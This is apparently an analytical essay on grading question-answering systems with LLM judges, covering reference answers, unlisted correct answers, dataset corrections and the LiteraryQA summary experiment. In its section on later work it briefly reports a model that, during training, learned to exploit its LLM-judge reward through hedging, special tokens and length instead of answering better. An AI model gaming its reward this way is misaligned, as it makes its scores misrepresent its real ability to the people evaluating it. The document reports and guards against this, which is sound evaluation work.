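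*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) offers a likely explanation. It had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts on their own merits, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale. Most responses look good in isolation, and a wrong date in a fluent sentence looks the same as the right one, so a judge with nothing to compare them with has little reason to mark them down.

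Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge that grades without them. If the judge accepts 80% of the sample without references and 60% with them, its reference-free scores are probably about 20 points too high on similar questions. The SimpleQA prompt places the reference between the question and the candidate answer. A developer who moves it should check the effect by regrading some answers before comparing new scores with old ones.

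### Several references for one question

Many datasets store several references for a question, but the SimpleQA prompt has room for only one. Pasting a list into that slot is risky because the judge may not be able to tell whether the items are alternatives or parts of a single answer. The reference "Malia and Sasha" requires both names. But the question of where Barack and Michelle Obama met, which Wei and colleagues mention, can be answered correctly with either "Chicago" or "the law firm Sidley & Austin". A judge that treats them as parts of one reference would reject an answer that gives only the city.

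One solution is to show the judge all the reference answers in a single call, as Feng and colleagues do, and to tell it that matching any one of them is enough.

Another is to make one call per reference and accept the candidate if any call finds a match. The developer can then use a single-reference prompt unchanged and can see which reference matched. But this costs more, and each call is another opportunity for a false accept. If the judge wrongly finds a match with probability p in each of n independent calls, it accepts a wrong answer with probability

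1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2% and five references, that is 9.6%. The true figure is probably lower, because the calls aren't independent and the same judge reading the same candidate will tend to repeat its mistakes. When the references are paraphrases, a correct answer gets several chances to match, which offers some compensation, but this benefit is lost when they are distinct answers, since a correct candidate usually matches only one of them.

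One shortcut is to keep one reference and discard the others. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* does this for NQ-Open, a set of questions with several references each, on the grounds that the judge can recognise equivalent answers by itself. This works when the references are names for the same thing, such as "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation", but a judge given only "Chicago" as the reference has no basis for accepting the law firm.

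### How much further references add

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested single and multiple references, though on a different task. Their judges, 11 openly available models, picked the better of two responses to an instruction, such as a request for a summary. Stronger models wrote the references. Accuracy was the share of cases in which the judge picked the response that people preferred.

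With one reference from GPT-4o, the judges' average accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.1%. The improvement depended on telling the judges how to use the reference, for example by checking the facts in each response against it. An older prompt that included the same references with little guidance reached only 74.0%. Weak judges gained the most. Compared with a basic prompt without references, Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose from 85.2% to 85.9%.

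References also raised the average rate at which two judges picked the same response, from 76.6% to 81.4%. Accuracy rose as well, which agreement alone wouldn't show, since a bad reference could lead all the judges to the same mistake.

Further references added little. Shi and colleagues had each judge make a separate call for every reference, with the references coming from different models, and took the majority verdict. Accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 81.8% with two, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. (The first figure happens to equal the agreement between judges, but measures something else.)

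Putting three references into one prompt made the judges less accurate. On four of the datasets, accuracy was 78.2% with a single reference and 78.9% with separate calls and a vote. With all three references in one prompt, it was 76.2% when the judge had to consider them together and 74.8% when it had to look for the best match with any of them. When the judge considered them together, nearly all the loss came from a dataset in which the worse response is deliberately attractive. This is some evidence for separate calls when references are long, but it is weaker evidence for a list of short answers, which a judge can easily read together.

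Further references added little in Shi and colleagues' task, but they may help more when a question has several distinct answers. In that task, every reference is another example of a good response to the same instruction, and the judge gets most of what it needs from the first. For a factual question, a second reference may be a different answer that the judge could not have inferred from the first. Suppose a question has three correct answers, and 50% of the systems that get it right give the first, 30% the second and 20% the third. A judge that follows the references will reject 50% of these correct answers if it has only the first reference, 20% if it has the first two, and none if it has all three. An additional reference helps to the extent that it covers correct answers the others miss, and a paraphrase covers almost none.

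Combining the calls by majority vote would also be wrong. Each correct candidate in this example matches only one of the three references, so the vote would reject every correct answer.

Kumar and colleagues also distinguish tasks with one acceptable answer from tasks with many. On 500 pairs where the reference fixed the one acceptable answer, seeing the reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919. They caution that part of this gain is mechanical, because a correct answer simply repeats the reference. When the judge checked 310 summaries for errors, where a reference is only one of many acceptable texts, the reference led it to flag more error-free sentences, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of their two scoring methods.

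Most of the evidence in favour of references comes from questions with a single correct answer. Wei and colleagues wrote SimpleQA so that every question would have only one. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of their multiple-choice questions, largely because these were too vague to have a single answer without the options. They state that their results don't apply to questions with several correct answers, for which a dataset would have to list as many of the distinct answers as possible.

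## Correct answers that the reference list misses

Few datasets list every correct answer to a question, so a judge that follows the references will wrongly reject some correct answers. A better judge can fix part of this problem, because it can recognise a reworded reference by comparing the two texts. But if a question asks why something happened in a novel, and the candidate answer gives a cause that no reference mentions, the judge needs evidence from outside the references.

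### Five kinds of mismatch

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) classified such mismatches in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. The table follows their categories, but merges two kinds of rewording and adds a category for outdated references. Some of the examples come from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), LiteraryQA and *A²SEARCH* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training search systems to give several answers to ambiguous questions. The unlisted answer about Indefer Jones is invented.

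| Kind of mismatch | Question | Reference answer | Correct answer that doesn't match | Can a judge settle it from the references? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | When did the game *Amnesia: The Dark Descent* come out? | "8 September 2010" | "September 8, 2010" | Yes |
| Different level of detail | Where did Hayranidil Kadın's husband die? | "Constantinople" | "Çırağan Palace" | Sometimes |
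| Different true answer | Why did Indefer Jones make his nephew his heir, although he preferred his niece? | "Because that was tradition" | "The nephew was his only male relative" | No |
| Another reading of the question | Who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love"? | "Warner Music Group" | "Sony Music Entertainment" | No |
| Wrong or out-of-date reference | What is the largest ethnic group in Mexico? | "K'iche" | "Mestizos" | Rarely |

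When an answer and the reference differ in detail, the reference can confirm the whole answer only if it is the more precise of the two. Kamalloo and colleagues mention the question of when the 50th star was added to the US flag, which both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" answer. If the reference is the full date, the judge can confirm that "1960" is true and needs only a rule on whether the year is enough. A reference of "1960" lets it confirm the year but not the day. Places are harder because the judge also needs outside knowledge, such as the fact that Çırağan Palace was in Constantinople.

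One LiteraryQA question asks why Indefer Jones, a character in a novel, chose his nephew as his heir. According to the summary, he believed that an estate should go to a male heir, and his nephew was his only male blood relative. Both facts explain the choice, but the question's two references give only the first. References for open-ended factual questions can also omit correct answers. Kamalloo and colleagues examined a question that asks for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and its references leave out the Postal Service.

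The record-label question has two answers because the singer, Rodney Crowell, recorded for labels belonging to both companies. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, distinguish an ambiguous question from a clear one with several right answers, such as a request to name a desert animal. The answer to an ambiguous question depends on what the user meant, so the best reply may be to ask. Their judge therefore marks a request for clarification as correct when a question is too vague to answer, whereas a judge that only compares replies with stored answers would reject it.

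A wrong reference is harder to spot when it is plausible or was once true than when it doesn't fit the question, like the one about undergraduates in the Zuleika item. For example, the answer to a question about the latest series of *Keeping Up with the Kardashians* changed with each new series. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared stored answers with current information from the web, and found the most outdated ones in BoolQ, an older set of yes/no questions. In 70% of its comparisons, the language models' answers were closer to the current facts than to the stored answers. Grading against those references would penalise correct, up-to-date answers.

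### How often it happens

Kamalloo and colleagues collected 1,490 different answers that 12 systems gave to 301 questions from NQ-Open. Two of the researchers graded them using a search engine, without knowing which answers were references. They accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Of these, 50.3% were rewordings, 20.6% answered questions that had several correct answers or several parts, and 15.0% differed from the reference in level of detail. The remaining 14% (approximately) came from ambiguous questions and wrong references.

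These omissions affected some systems much more than others. When its prompt included sample questions and answers, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 33.9% under exact match and ranked eleventh of the 12 systems. Under human grading, it scored 75.8% and ranked first.

GPT-4, given the question and the reference, still rejected 137 of the 493 answers. It accepted most of the rewordings and differences in detail, but failed on roughly half of the questions with several answers and on nearly all the cases involving ambiguity or a wrong reference. Comparing answers with the references therefore could not have settled most of the remaining errors. Current models know more and might accept more of these answers, but they would be relying on memory instead of applying the references.

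Zhang, Niu and colleagues looked for unlisted answers on a larger scale and found at least one, with supporting text, for 19.0% of 49,938 training questions. The share was 27.6% for MuSiQue (whose questions combine several facts), 19.3% for Natural Questions (the source of NQ-Open) and 7.2% for 2Wiki. In the test sets, the share ranged from 7.0% for TriviaQA to 19.7% for MuSiQue.

These figures include differences in detail as well as real ambiguity, and they depend on how many answers the researchers collected. They are also shares of questions, not of grading errors. If 19% of questions have an unlisted answer and a system gives that answer on a quarter of them, a judge that follows the references strictly will lower the system's score by almost five percentage points.

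The best figures for stories come from LiteraryQA, for which Bonomo and colleagues audited 583 NarrativeQA items from 20 books before correcting them. The two annotators found 87% and 85% of the first references acceptable, and 82% and 75% of the second. Their Cohen's κ was about 0.7 for both sets.

The annotators applied a strict standard and could reject a reference for a typo or a missing apostrophe, which a judge can easily ignore. The share of references that would mislead a judge is therefore probably well below the 13% to 25% they rejected. However, the audit didn't measure how many questions had correct answers missing from the references.

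### Adding answers to the list

The obvious remedy is to add the missing answers to the list. Kamalloo and colleagues added every answer their graders accepted, which made exact match fair to the 12 systems they had tested. The work was slow, and a third person had to decide the 202 of 1,490 answers on which the two graders disagreed. A new system may also give correct answers that none of the 12 gave, and someone would then have to grade those too.

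Storing answers as search patterns covers many wordings at once, but it still misses some correct answers. On 444 questions from a 2002 competition that had such patterns, human grading gave systems 9.9 points more on average than pattern matching did.

Some datasets have longer lists of reference answers. In AmbigQA, people added answers for other readings of questions from Natural Questions, and the test set averages 2.1 answers per question. MAQA has questions with lists of correct answers, and EverGreenQA covers questions whose answers change over time.

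Zhang, Niu and colleagues automated the search for alternative correct answers. Five models with access to a search tool answered each question 16 times. The researchers removed answers that meant the same as the reference. If a model never gave the reference answer to a question, they also removed all its answers to that question, since it probably couldn't solve it. They asked four stronger models whether the retrieved passages supported each remaining answer. For each rule for combining the four models' votes, two of the researchers checked 100 accepted answers by hand.

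| Votes required, out of four | Answers kept | Valid according to the human check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,986 | 64% |
| 2 | 36,096 | 79% |
| 3 | 19,529 | 96% |
| 4 | 9,655 | 99% |

They chose three votes. If the samples were typical, that rule kept about 18,700 valid answers, compared with about 36,500 under the one-vote rule (both counts include some duplicates). The three-vote rule therefore made the list more reliable but left out about half of the valid answers that the pipeline had found. That may be the right choice, because every wrong answer on the list leads a judge to accept the same mistake from any system.

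The passages also came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the method couldn't find evidence for anything more recent. Lists written by models may be less varied than lists written by people. *References Matter* (2025) found that model-written summaries were less varied than human-written ones, though it also found that automatic scores tended to agree better with human ratings when there were more human-written references.

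A longer reference list works best when a question has a small, closed set of answers. It works badly for questions about motives in a novel, where a reader can often name another cause or describe the same cause more broadly.

### Correcting the references

To correct NarrativeQA, Bonomo and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the book's summary and asked it to check each question, then each reference answer. The model had to rewrite any it found unacceptable, changing as little as possible. It changed 1,608 of 4,223 items (38%).

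That isn't an error rate, because many of the changes were unnecessary. When the question was whom a boy was sent to live with after his mother's death, Claude replaced the correct reference answer, "Aunt and uncle", with a full sentence that named all three people. The annotators examined 176 changed items. They found about 96% of the corrections sound when Claude had changed only the question or only the answers, but 65% when it had changed both, so Bonomo and colleagues dropped all 308 items with both changed from the test set.

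The two annotators each spent about 30 hours checking 583 items and their corrections, or roughly six minutes of combined work per item. At that rate, checking all 4,223 would take about 435 hours. A team without that much time could still check the items on which a judge rejects the answers of several good systems, since a wrong reference is a likely cause.

A model that corrects references may also raise its own scores when it is tested on them. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote some of the corrected references for Bonomo and colleagues and was one of the systems they tested. On the same 138 books, its exact-match score rose from 1.2% with the original items to 4.3% with the corrected ones, and its ROUGE-L rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's exact-match score fell from 2.5% to 1.6%, while its ROUGE-L barely changed, from 22.9 to 23.0. Bonomo and colleagues take the scores as a sign that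 the data became cleaner, but Claude may also have gained because some references were in its own style. A judge model should be less sensitive to style than these word-matching metrics are, but it is still safer to have a model outside the test make the corrections.

Correcting the references doesn't help with missing answers. The guidelines required "a single, precise response", so Claude could repair a reference but not add an alternative. In the Indefer Jones item, Claude reworded the question and left both references as "Because that was tradition". The answer that the nephew was the only male relative still matches neither reference.

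### Writing questions with only one answer

Another approach is to narrow the question so that the reference list is complete. Goloburda and colleagues started with MAQA questions that had several answers and picked one answer to each at random. They then had GPT-5 rewrite each question so that only that answer was correct. Annotators checked every rewritten question with a web search, fixed some by hand and rejected those that were hard to convert.

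They also wrote a second version of each question that asks for any one of the listed answers. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two correct answers, and a judge given both can grade it from the references. This version keeps more of the original question, but the list has to be complete.

Both versions need human checking, and both change what the test measures. The final dataset has 539 questions of each type and leaves out those that were hard to convert. With stories, these would mainly be questions about causes and motives, which are often the reason for using a novel. One such question could be converted to ask which belief about inheritance led Indefer Jones to choose his nephew, but that wording gives away half the answer.

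### Adapting the reference to the response

*REVISEVAL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) creates a new reference for each response. A language model revises the response, or returns it unchanged if it is already good enough. The judge then grades the original against the revision. Each grade takes two model calls and needs no human-written reference.

The idea suits tasks where good responses can differ completely. In one example, a model had to finish a story about a two-year-old eating an apple. In the human reference, the child chokes at a party, while in the response being graded, he drops some apples. People gave this response's ending 3.8 out of 5. The judge gave it 1 when using the human reference and 3 when using a revision of the response that kept the dropped apples and fixed the prose.

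The table shows how closely GPT-4's grades followed human ratings on two of the tasks, measured by Kendall's τ.

| Task | No reference | Human reference | Revised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Translation | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

For stories, the judge did much better with the revision than with the human reference, but mostly because the human reference had made it worse. The revision added very little compared with using no reference. For translation, where good responses resemble one another, the human reference was as useful as the revision.

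The method is least convincing for short factual answers. If the revising model rates an answer as correct, it returns the answer unchanged and the judge finds a perfect match. Otherwise, it substitutes its own answer. Either way, the grade depends on what the revising model learned in training, not on the stored reference.

The evidence on factual tasks is mixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between a right and a wrong response to questions from GPQA, a very difficult science test, without showing it the true answer. Revising an answer raised its accuracy only from 69.4% to 70.9%. On JudgeBench, a test of whether judges notice factual and logical errors, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 64.0%. Revising an answer may therefore help a model notice mistakes it would otherwise overlook, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. The judge needs an outside text for that, such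 as a summary of the source.

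## Adding a summary: the LiteraryQA experiment

In their work on LiteraryQA, Bonomo and colleagues examined which automatic scores rank systems as people do. They tested three judge models with and without the book's summary, and every judge's ranking was closer to the human one with the summary. However, the experiment ranked only seven systems, and it is unclear from the paper which human grades served as the standard.

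### Seven systems and two human graders

The researchers drew 500 questions at random from each of two datasets, LiteraryQA and NarrativeQA. Seven language models answered them using the text of the book, cut short if it was too long for the model. Five were openly available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, NExtLong 8B, GLM-4 9B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The other two, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, were commercial. This produced 3,500 answers per dataset.

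Two of the paper's three authors graded all 7,000 answers from 1 to 5, once with only the question and its two references and once with the book's summary as well. They estimate that the work took about 50 hours. If each of them spent that long on both rounds combined, a grade took 13 seconds on average. That is enough time to grade a five-word answer, but it leaves little time to look for details in a summary, even though a grader only has to find the relevant sentence once for all seven answers to a question.

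The two graders' grades correlated at a Kendall's τ of 0.79 for LiteraryQA and 0.81 for NarrativeQA. The paper reports only one figure per dataset, so it is unclear whether the graders agreed more when they had the summary.

The judges were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Prometheus 2 7B, a small open model trained to grade answers by any rubric the user supplies. They used the same rubric as the human graders. In the summary-based setting, they were also allowed to disregard the reference answers.

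### A top grade tied to the references

The table paraphrases the rubric and adds which text each grade depends on.

| Grade | Meaning | Text it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely wrong | None named |
| 2 | Mostly off the question, but with something related to the reference | References |
| 3 | Partly correct: has errors, leaves out something essential, or adds major information that the grader can't confirm | References, or the summary in the summary-based setting |
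| 4 | Correct, but with minor details that the grader can't confirm | References, or the summary in the summary-based setting |
| 5 | Identical to a reference, or a paraphrase with the same meaning | References |

This scale has no obvious score for a correct answer that matches no reference. The summary fully supports the answer that Indefer Jones's nephew was his only male relative, but the answer doesn't paraphrase either reference, so it doesn't meet the definition of a 5. A 4 is for answers with details that the grader can't confirm, and this one has none. A judge that uses its permission to disregard the references will probably give a 5 anyway, while one that follows the definitions may give a 4 or even a 2. The human graders had the same problem. The rubric is therefore poorly suited to testing whether a summary lets a judge accept unlisted answers, and it may have hidden part of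 the summary's benefit.

The summary has a clearer role in grades 3 and 4, which depend on whether the grader can confirm additional details. One example in the README for Bonomo and colleagues' code is the question of why Terra is at war with Proxima Centauri in Philip K. Dick's *The Variable Man*. Both references say that the Centaurian Empire won't let Terra expand. The sample answer, that the empire hems Terra in, is essentially the same, but it adds that this cuts Terra off from other systems. A judge with only the references can't confirm the addition and might give a 4. If the summary confirms it, the same judge can give a 5.

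### The correlations

The table shows the system-level τ between each grader and the human grades, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Grader | LiteraryQA: references only | LiteraryQA: with summary | NarrativeQA: references only | NarrativeQA: with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.45 [−0.05, 0.88] | 0.69 [0.33, 0.98] | 0.22 [−0.24, 0.68] | 0.32 [−0.05, 0.68] |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.37 [−0.14, 0.81] | 0.52 [0.09, 0.90] | 0.31 [−0.14, 0.78] | 0.58 [0.20, 0.90] |
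| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 [−0.14, 0.71] | 0.56 [0.20, 0.90] | 0.35 [−0.10, 0.81] | 0.51 [0.09, 0.90] |
| METEOR | 0.44 [0.14, 0.81] | – | 0.15 [−0.33, 0.62] | – |

Adding the summary raised τ in all six comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.27. With references alone, every judge's interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one. With the summary, only the interval for Prometheus on NarrativeQA still includes zero.

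METEOR did better on LiteraryQA than GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with references alone, and about as well as Prometheus. The other automatic metrics (exact match, token F1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore) all scored between −0.05 and 0.07 on both datasets. Bonomo and colleagues suggest that METEOR is less affected by flawed references because it matches synonyms and word stems. The weight it gives to recall may matter just as much, because a system loses little by putting a correct answer in a full sentence. In a check on Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, METEOR was the only word-matching metric that stayed steady when answers were much longer or shorter than the references.

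METEOR still isn't a substitute for a judge. The published LiteraryQA scores put Claude 3.5 Haiku sixth of the seven systems under METEOR and first under Prometheus. The two graders agree on the order of only 12 of the 21 pairs of systems, little better than chance, so their similar correlations with the human grades must come partly from agreeing with those grades on different pairs. The paper doesn't give the average human grade for each system, so a reader can't check which ranking of Claude is closer to the human one.

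### How strong the evidence is

Each pair that changes order makes a difference of about 0.095, so the six gains are each equivalent to between one and three pairs changing order, with an average of two.

The published figures also can't be the τ of a single ranking. The paper gives 0.0325 for exact match on NarrativeQA, but the smallest positive τ possible with seven systems is 1/21, or 0.048. The figures are probably averages over many resampled sets of questions, though the paper doesn't explain how it calculated them or the intervals. Such averages tend to understate a strong correlation, because resampling changes the order of systems with similar scores. The judges' correlations on the full 500 questions may therefore be somewhat higher than those in the table.

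Several of the systems have similar scores. Prometheus's averages on LiteraryQA range from 2.84 for NExtLong to 3.30 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four of the 21 pairs of systems differ by less than 0.03. If individual grades have a standard deviation of about 1.5, an average over 500 answers has a standard error of about 0.07. The order within those four pairs is then close to random, and reversing two or three of them would be enough to produce a typical gain.

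Prometheus can detect large differences. It gave the five open models average scores of 1.6 to 1.9 when they had only the book's title, 2.8 to 3.1 when they had the whole book, and 4.0 to 4.2 when they had the summary instead. (Giving the summary to these models is different from giving it to the judge.) But the τ values measure whether the judge can rank models of similar ability correctly, which is harder.

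In all six comparisons, each setting's interval contains the other setting's estimate. The gains could still be real, because the judge graded the same answers in both settings, so much of the uncertainty is common to both estimates and would cancel out in an interval for the difference. Bonomo and colleagues didn't publish such an interval.

That all six changes went the same way is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, all six would be positive by chance only once in 64 times. But the three judges for each dataset graded the same answers, used the same summaries and were compared with the same human grades, so whatever favoured one judge probably favoured the others. If the results amount to only two independent observations, one per dataset, both would be positive by chance a quarter of the time. Even those two aren't fully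 independent, because the datasets share the same seven systems and human graders.

The summary probably did help, since there is good reason to expect it to and no result points the other way. The size of the benefit is much less certain. The 0.69 figure is the highest of six noisy estimates in the summary-based setting, and the highest of several such estimates is usually too high.

### Did the summary free the judge from the references?

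Bonomo and colleagues attribute the gains to the summary freeing the judge from the restrictions of the references, since a question about a whole book may have several valid answers. This is plausible, especially because the systems differ greatly in how closely they follow the references' wording. τ can rise only if a judge that keeps to the references marks some systems down more than others. NExtLong's answers matched a reference exactly 20% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 2% for Gemini, so such a judge could easily overrate a system like NExtLong.

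But a summary can help a judge in other ways. The judge can use it to confirm additional details, as in the *Variable Man* example, which also benefits systems whose answers are longer than the references. The judge can also use it to identify characters, and so recognise a match it would otherwise miss, or to catch a wrong answer that resembles a reference. Any of these could raise τ even if the judge never accepts an answer that is missing from the references.

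To tell these apart, a researcher would have to count how many of the answers whose grades changed matched no reference but were supported by the summary. The paper reports only correlations. Its one graph of the judge's scores in both settings covers Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers and standardises each set of scores to an average of zero, so it can't show whether the summary raised the judge's average score.

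The results for Prometheus do not fit the explanation well. With references alone, its τ was 0.23 lower on NarrativeQA than on LiteraryQA, and Bonomo and colleagues suggest that a model of its size struggles with NarrativeQA's flawed references. If the summary had made Prometheus less dependent on the references, the gap should have shrunk, but it grew to 0.37. Prometheus may have kept relying on the references even though it was allowed to disregard them, but the estimates are so uncertain that the differences could also be chance. The summary helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more on NarrativeQA than on LiteraryQA, as one would expect if it helped the judge grade correctly despite bad references.

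The summary-checking test by Kumar and colleagues shows that a judge given a better text won't necessarily use it. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the news article that a summary was based on, but 0.552 with a human-written reference summary instead, no better than the 0.565 it reached with neither. When the judge had both texts, it seemed to rely mainly on the reference. The test covered only one judge and one set of articles, and checking a summary differs from grading an answer. Still, the finding suggests that in LiteraryQA, the instruction allowing the judge to disregard the references may have mattered as much as the summary itself. Bonomo and colleagues always added the two together, so their experiment can't separate the effects.

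### Which human grades were the standard

The human graders also worked in both settings, but the paper doesn't specify which of their grades it compared with which judge. The same increase in τ would mean different things depending on the comparison.

| Human grades used as the standard | What a higher τ would mean |
|---|---|
| Those from the judge's own setting, so that the standard changes with the judge | The judge improved, the human grades became easier to match, or both |
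| Those given with the summary, in both settings | The judge came closer to better-informed graders |
| Those given with references only, in both settings | The summary helped the judge apply the references, not depart from them |

The paper's wording most naturally suggests a changing standard. Bonomo and colleagues write that they gave the judges additional context, as they had done during annotation, and they use the same two names for the judges' settings and the graders' settings. But they also refer to the human judgments as a single set, with one agreement figure per dataset. The project's README doesn't settle the matter, because it mentions the seven systems' answers and a scoring script with an optional summary field, but no human grades.

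If the standard did change, the human grades alone could account for part of the gain. Suppose a wordy system adds true details to its answers. Without the summary, neither the human graders nor the judge can confirm these details, so each has to guess whether they are minor enough for a 4 or serious enough for a 3. With the summary, they can all check the same sentences and will tend to agree more, because the task is clearer for everyone. A developer who only wants the judge to match well-informed people may not mind that.

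The reference-only grades may also reflect what the graders remembered from the summaries. The paper doesn't give the order of the two grading rounds, and a grader who has read a summary can't forget it. Two of the three authors had also audited items from 20 of the books against their summaries, so at least one of them both audited and graded. If the graders drew on that knowledge, the judges without a summary were compared with people who had more information. That would make the summary look more useful than it would in a comparison with graders who had seen only the references.

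### Did cleaning the dataset help the judges?

Bonomo and colleagues also compare the two datasets to show that their corrections worked. They write that every judge correlated better with human judgments on LiteraryQA than on NarrativeQA, both with references alone and with the summary. Their table contradicts this in both settings. With references alone, GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.35 on NarrativeQA and 0.33 on LiteraryQA. With the summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.58 on NarrativeQA and 0.52 on LiteraryQA.

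The other four comparisons favour LiteraryQA, but only the two for Prometheus show a large difference. For the two larger judges, the average difference between the datasets is less than 0.01. Prometheus was the best of the three judges on LiteraryQA in both settings and the worst on NarrativeQA in both. Its 0.69 is therefore weak evidence that a small judge is as good as a large one, and a developer with a different set of questions shouldn't choose it based on that figure.

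The corrections may still have improved the dataset. System-level correlations over seven systems are a coarse measure of this, and the direct checks of the corrected items are better evidence. The correlations for the word-matching scores are weak evidence for the same reason. Bonomo and colleagues take the higher correlations of exact match, F1 and ROUGE-L on LiteraryQA as a sign of cleaner references, but these rose only from about 0.03 to about 0.06, less than a third of the change that one pair of systems switching order would produce.

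### Later work

Bonomo and colleagues recommend summary-based judges for future work, but later papers have used the dataset and its findings in other ways. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about books by searching the text and keeping notes. They tested it on 1,940 LiteraryQA questions from their own split of the data and on three other sets of questions about novels. Their judge was Qwen3-235B, which is newer and much larger than Prometheus. They gave it the SimpleQA prompt, which has no place for a summary.

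On LiteraryQA, that judge accepted 70.2% of MEMENTO's answers and 71.2% of those from GLM-5.3, a model about a hundred times larger that used the same tools. That one-point gap is about 19 questions, so a judge with the summary could reverse the order if MEMENTO gave a few more correct answers that were missing from the references than GLM-5.3 did. With the whole book in its context, GLM-5.3 scored 76.6%, about 124 questions ahead of MEMENTO, and that lead is much less likely to be reversed.

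Zhang, Hwang and colleagues used a smaller judge, Qwen3-14B, to reward the model during training, and in early runs the model often learned to exploit the judge instead of answering better. They then screened answers for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length before grading them, and used a different judge for the final test. One training run still showed a false jump in accuracy, after which they tightened the limit on answer length. The LiteraryQA experiment couldn't have revealed this problem. Its correlations come from off-the-shelf models, so they don't show how well a judge would rank a system trained to earn high scores from it.

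Some of the LiteraryQA researchers later chose a cheaper method for *INDAQA2* (Gioffré, Moroni and colleagues, 2026), an Italian benchmark with 25,221 questions about 461 books. They score free-text answers with METEOR and a form of exact match, and cite LiteraryQA as evidence that METEOR is the more reliable of such metrics. They acknowledge that judge models come closer to human grades, but decided against them because of their cost, possible biases and the difficulty of reproducing their scores. They also have summaries for 362 of the books, so they could have used a summary-based judge for those.

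In one of the paper's examples, the question asks where a marchioness was going, and the reference answers say Bologna. One model answered that she wasn't going anywhere but was sitting in a drawing room in Bologna, which got a METEOR score of 0.31. Another wrong answer, that she was going to lunch with a count, got 0.13. The first answer is no more correct than the second and scores higher largely because it names the city. The correct answer got the highest score, 0.89, but an average over thousands of questions will include a good deal of undeserved credit like this.

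*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), a paper on generating literary reviews, overstates the LiteraryQA result. It describes the result as showing that judges recover human-like rankings "under a reference-based protocol". But with references alone, the judges' correlations on LiteraryQA were 0.33 to 0.45, and all of their intervals included zero. The strong correlations came from judges that also had the summary.

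None of these papers repeats the comparison between judges with and without a summary. Bonomo's doctoral thesis extends the approach to Italian and reports that differences between metrics there reinforce the LiteraryQA findings. These differences show that the choice of metric matters in a second language too, but someone would have to grade the Italian answers by hand to find out which metric is right.

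## How context changes a single verdict, and which context to give

LiteraryQA's correlations compare whole systems, so they don't show how a summary changes the grade of a single answer. The question about how Zuleika leaves Oxford is a useful example because it has one good reference answer and one faulty one.

### One question, four answers

The four answers in the table are made up for illustration. The judge has the item's original references, "On a train" and "All of the undergraduate students". In the last column, it also has the line of the summary in which Zuleika orders a special train for the next morning. The verdicts are the ones the texts support, though a real judge might decide differently.

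| Candidate answer | Question only | References | References and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "By rail" (paraphrase of the good reference) | Open: plausible, but the judge has nothing to check it against | Correct: means the same as "On a train" | Correct |
| "On a special train the next morning" (correct, with extra detail) | Open | Correct about the train, but the rest has no support | Correct in full |
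| "All of the undergraduates" (matches the faulty reference) | Wrong: doesn't say how she travels | Correct: matches a reference | Wrong: the summary has her leaving by train |
| "In a hired carriage" (plausible invention) | Open | Wrong: matches neither reference | Wrong: the summary has her leaving by train |

The summary does not change the verdict on the paraphrase, because the judge can recognise it from the references alone. It matters more for the answer with extra detail, which the judge can fully confirm only with the summary.

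For the answer about undergraduates, a judge that follows the references does worse than one that has only the question, because the faulty reference leads it to mark an obviously wrong answer correct. The summary gives the judge grounds to reject the answer after all.

The answer with the invented carriage fails with or without the summary, because Zuleika could hardly have left by both train and carriage. A mismatch with the reference is much weaker evidence of an error when a question has several possible answers, as with a character's motives.

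The summary can also lack details the judge needs. In the corrected reference, Zuleika's train goes to Cambridge, but the part of the summary that Bonomo and colleagues print doesn't give a destination. A judge with only those lines could neither confirm "a special train to Cambridge" nor refute "a special train to London", while a judge with the novel could do both.

### What the added text does

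Context can prevent both kinds of grading error, but not every use of it helps with both.

| What the text does | Example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Supports an answer that the references lack | Indefer Jones's nephew was his only male relative | False reject |
| Confirms an added detail | Zuleika's train leaves "the next morning" | False reject |
| Refutes an added detail | Zuleika's train leaves "the same evening" | False accept |
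| Exposes a bad reference | "All of the undergraduate students" | Both |
| Shows what the question means | A new crew, not a new ship, comes from Liverpool | Both |

The last example is from Joseph Conrad's story *Youth*. A NarrativeQA question asks why a new ship is brought in from Liverpool, and both references answer that rats had abandoned the old one. According to the summary, a new crew came, not a new ship. A system that has read the story carefully might reply that there was no new ship. A judge with only the references would probably reject that reply. A judge with the summary can tell that the question is mistaken, and can also reject an answer that invents a history for the new ship.

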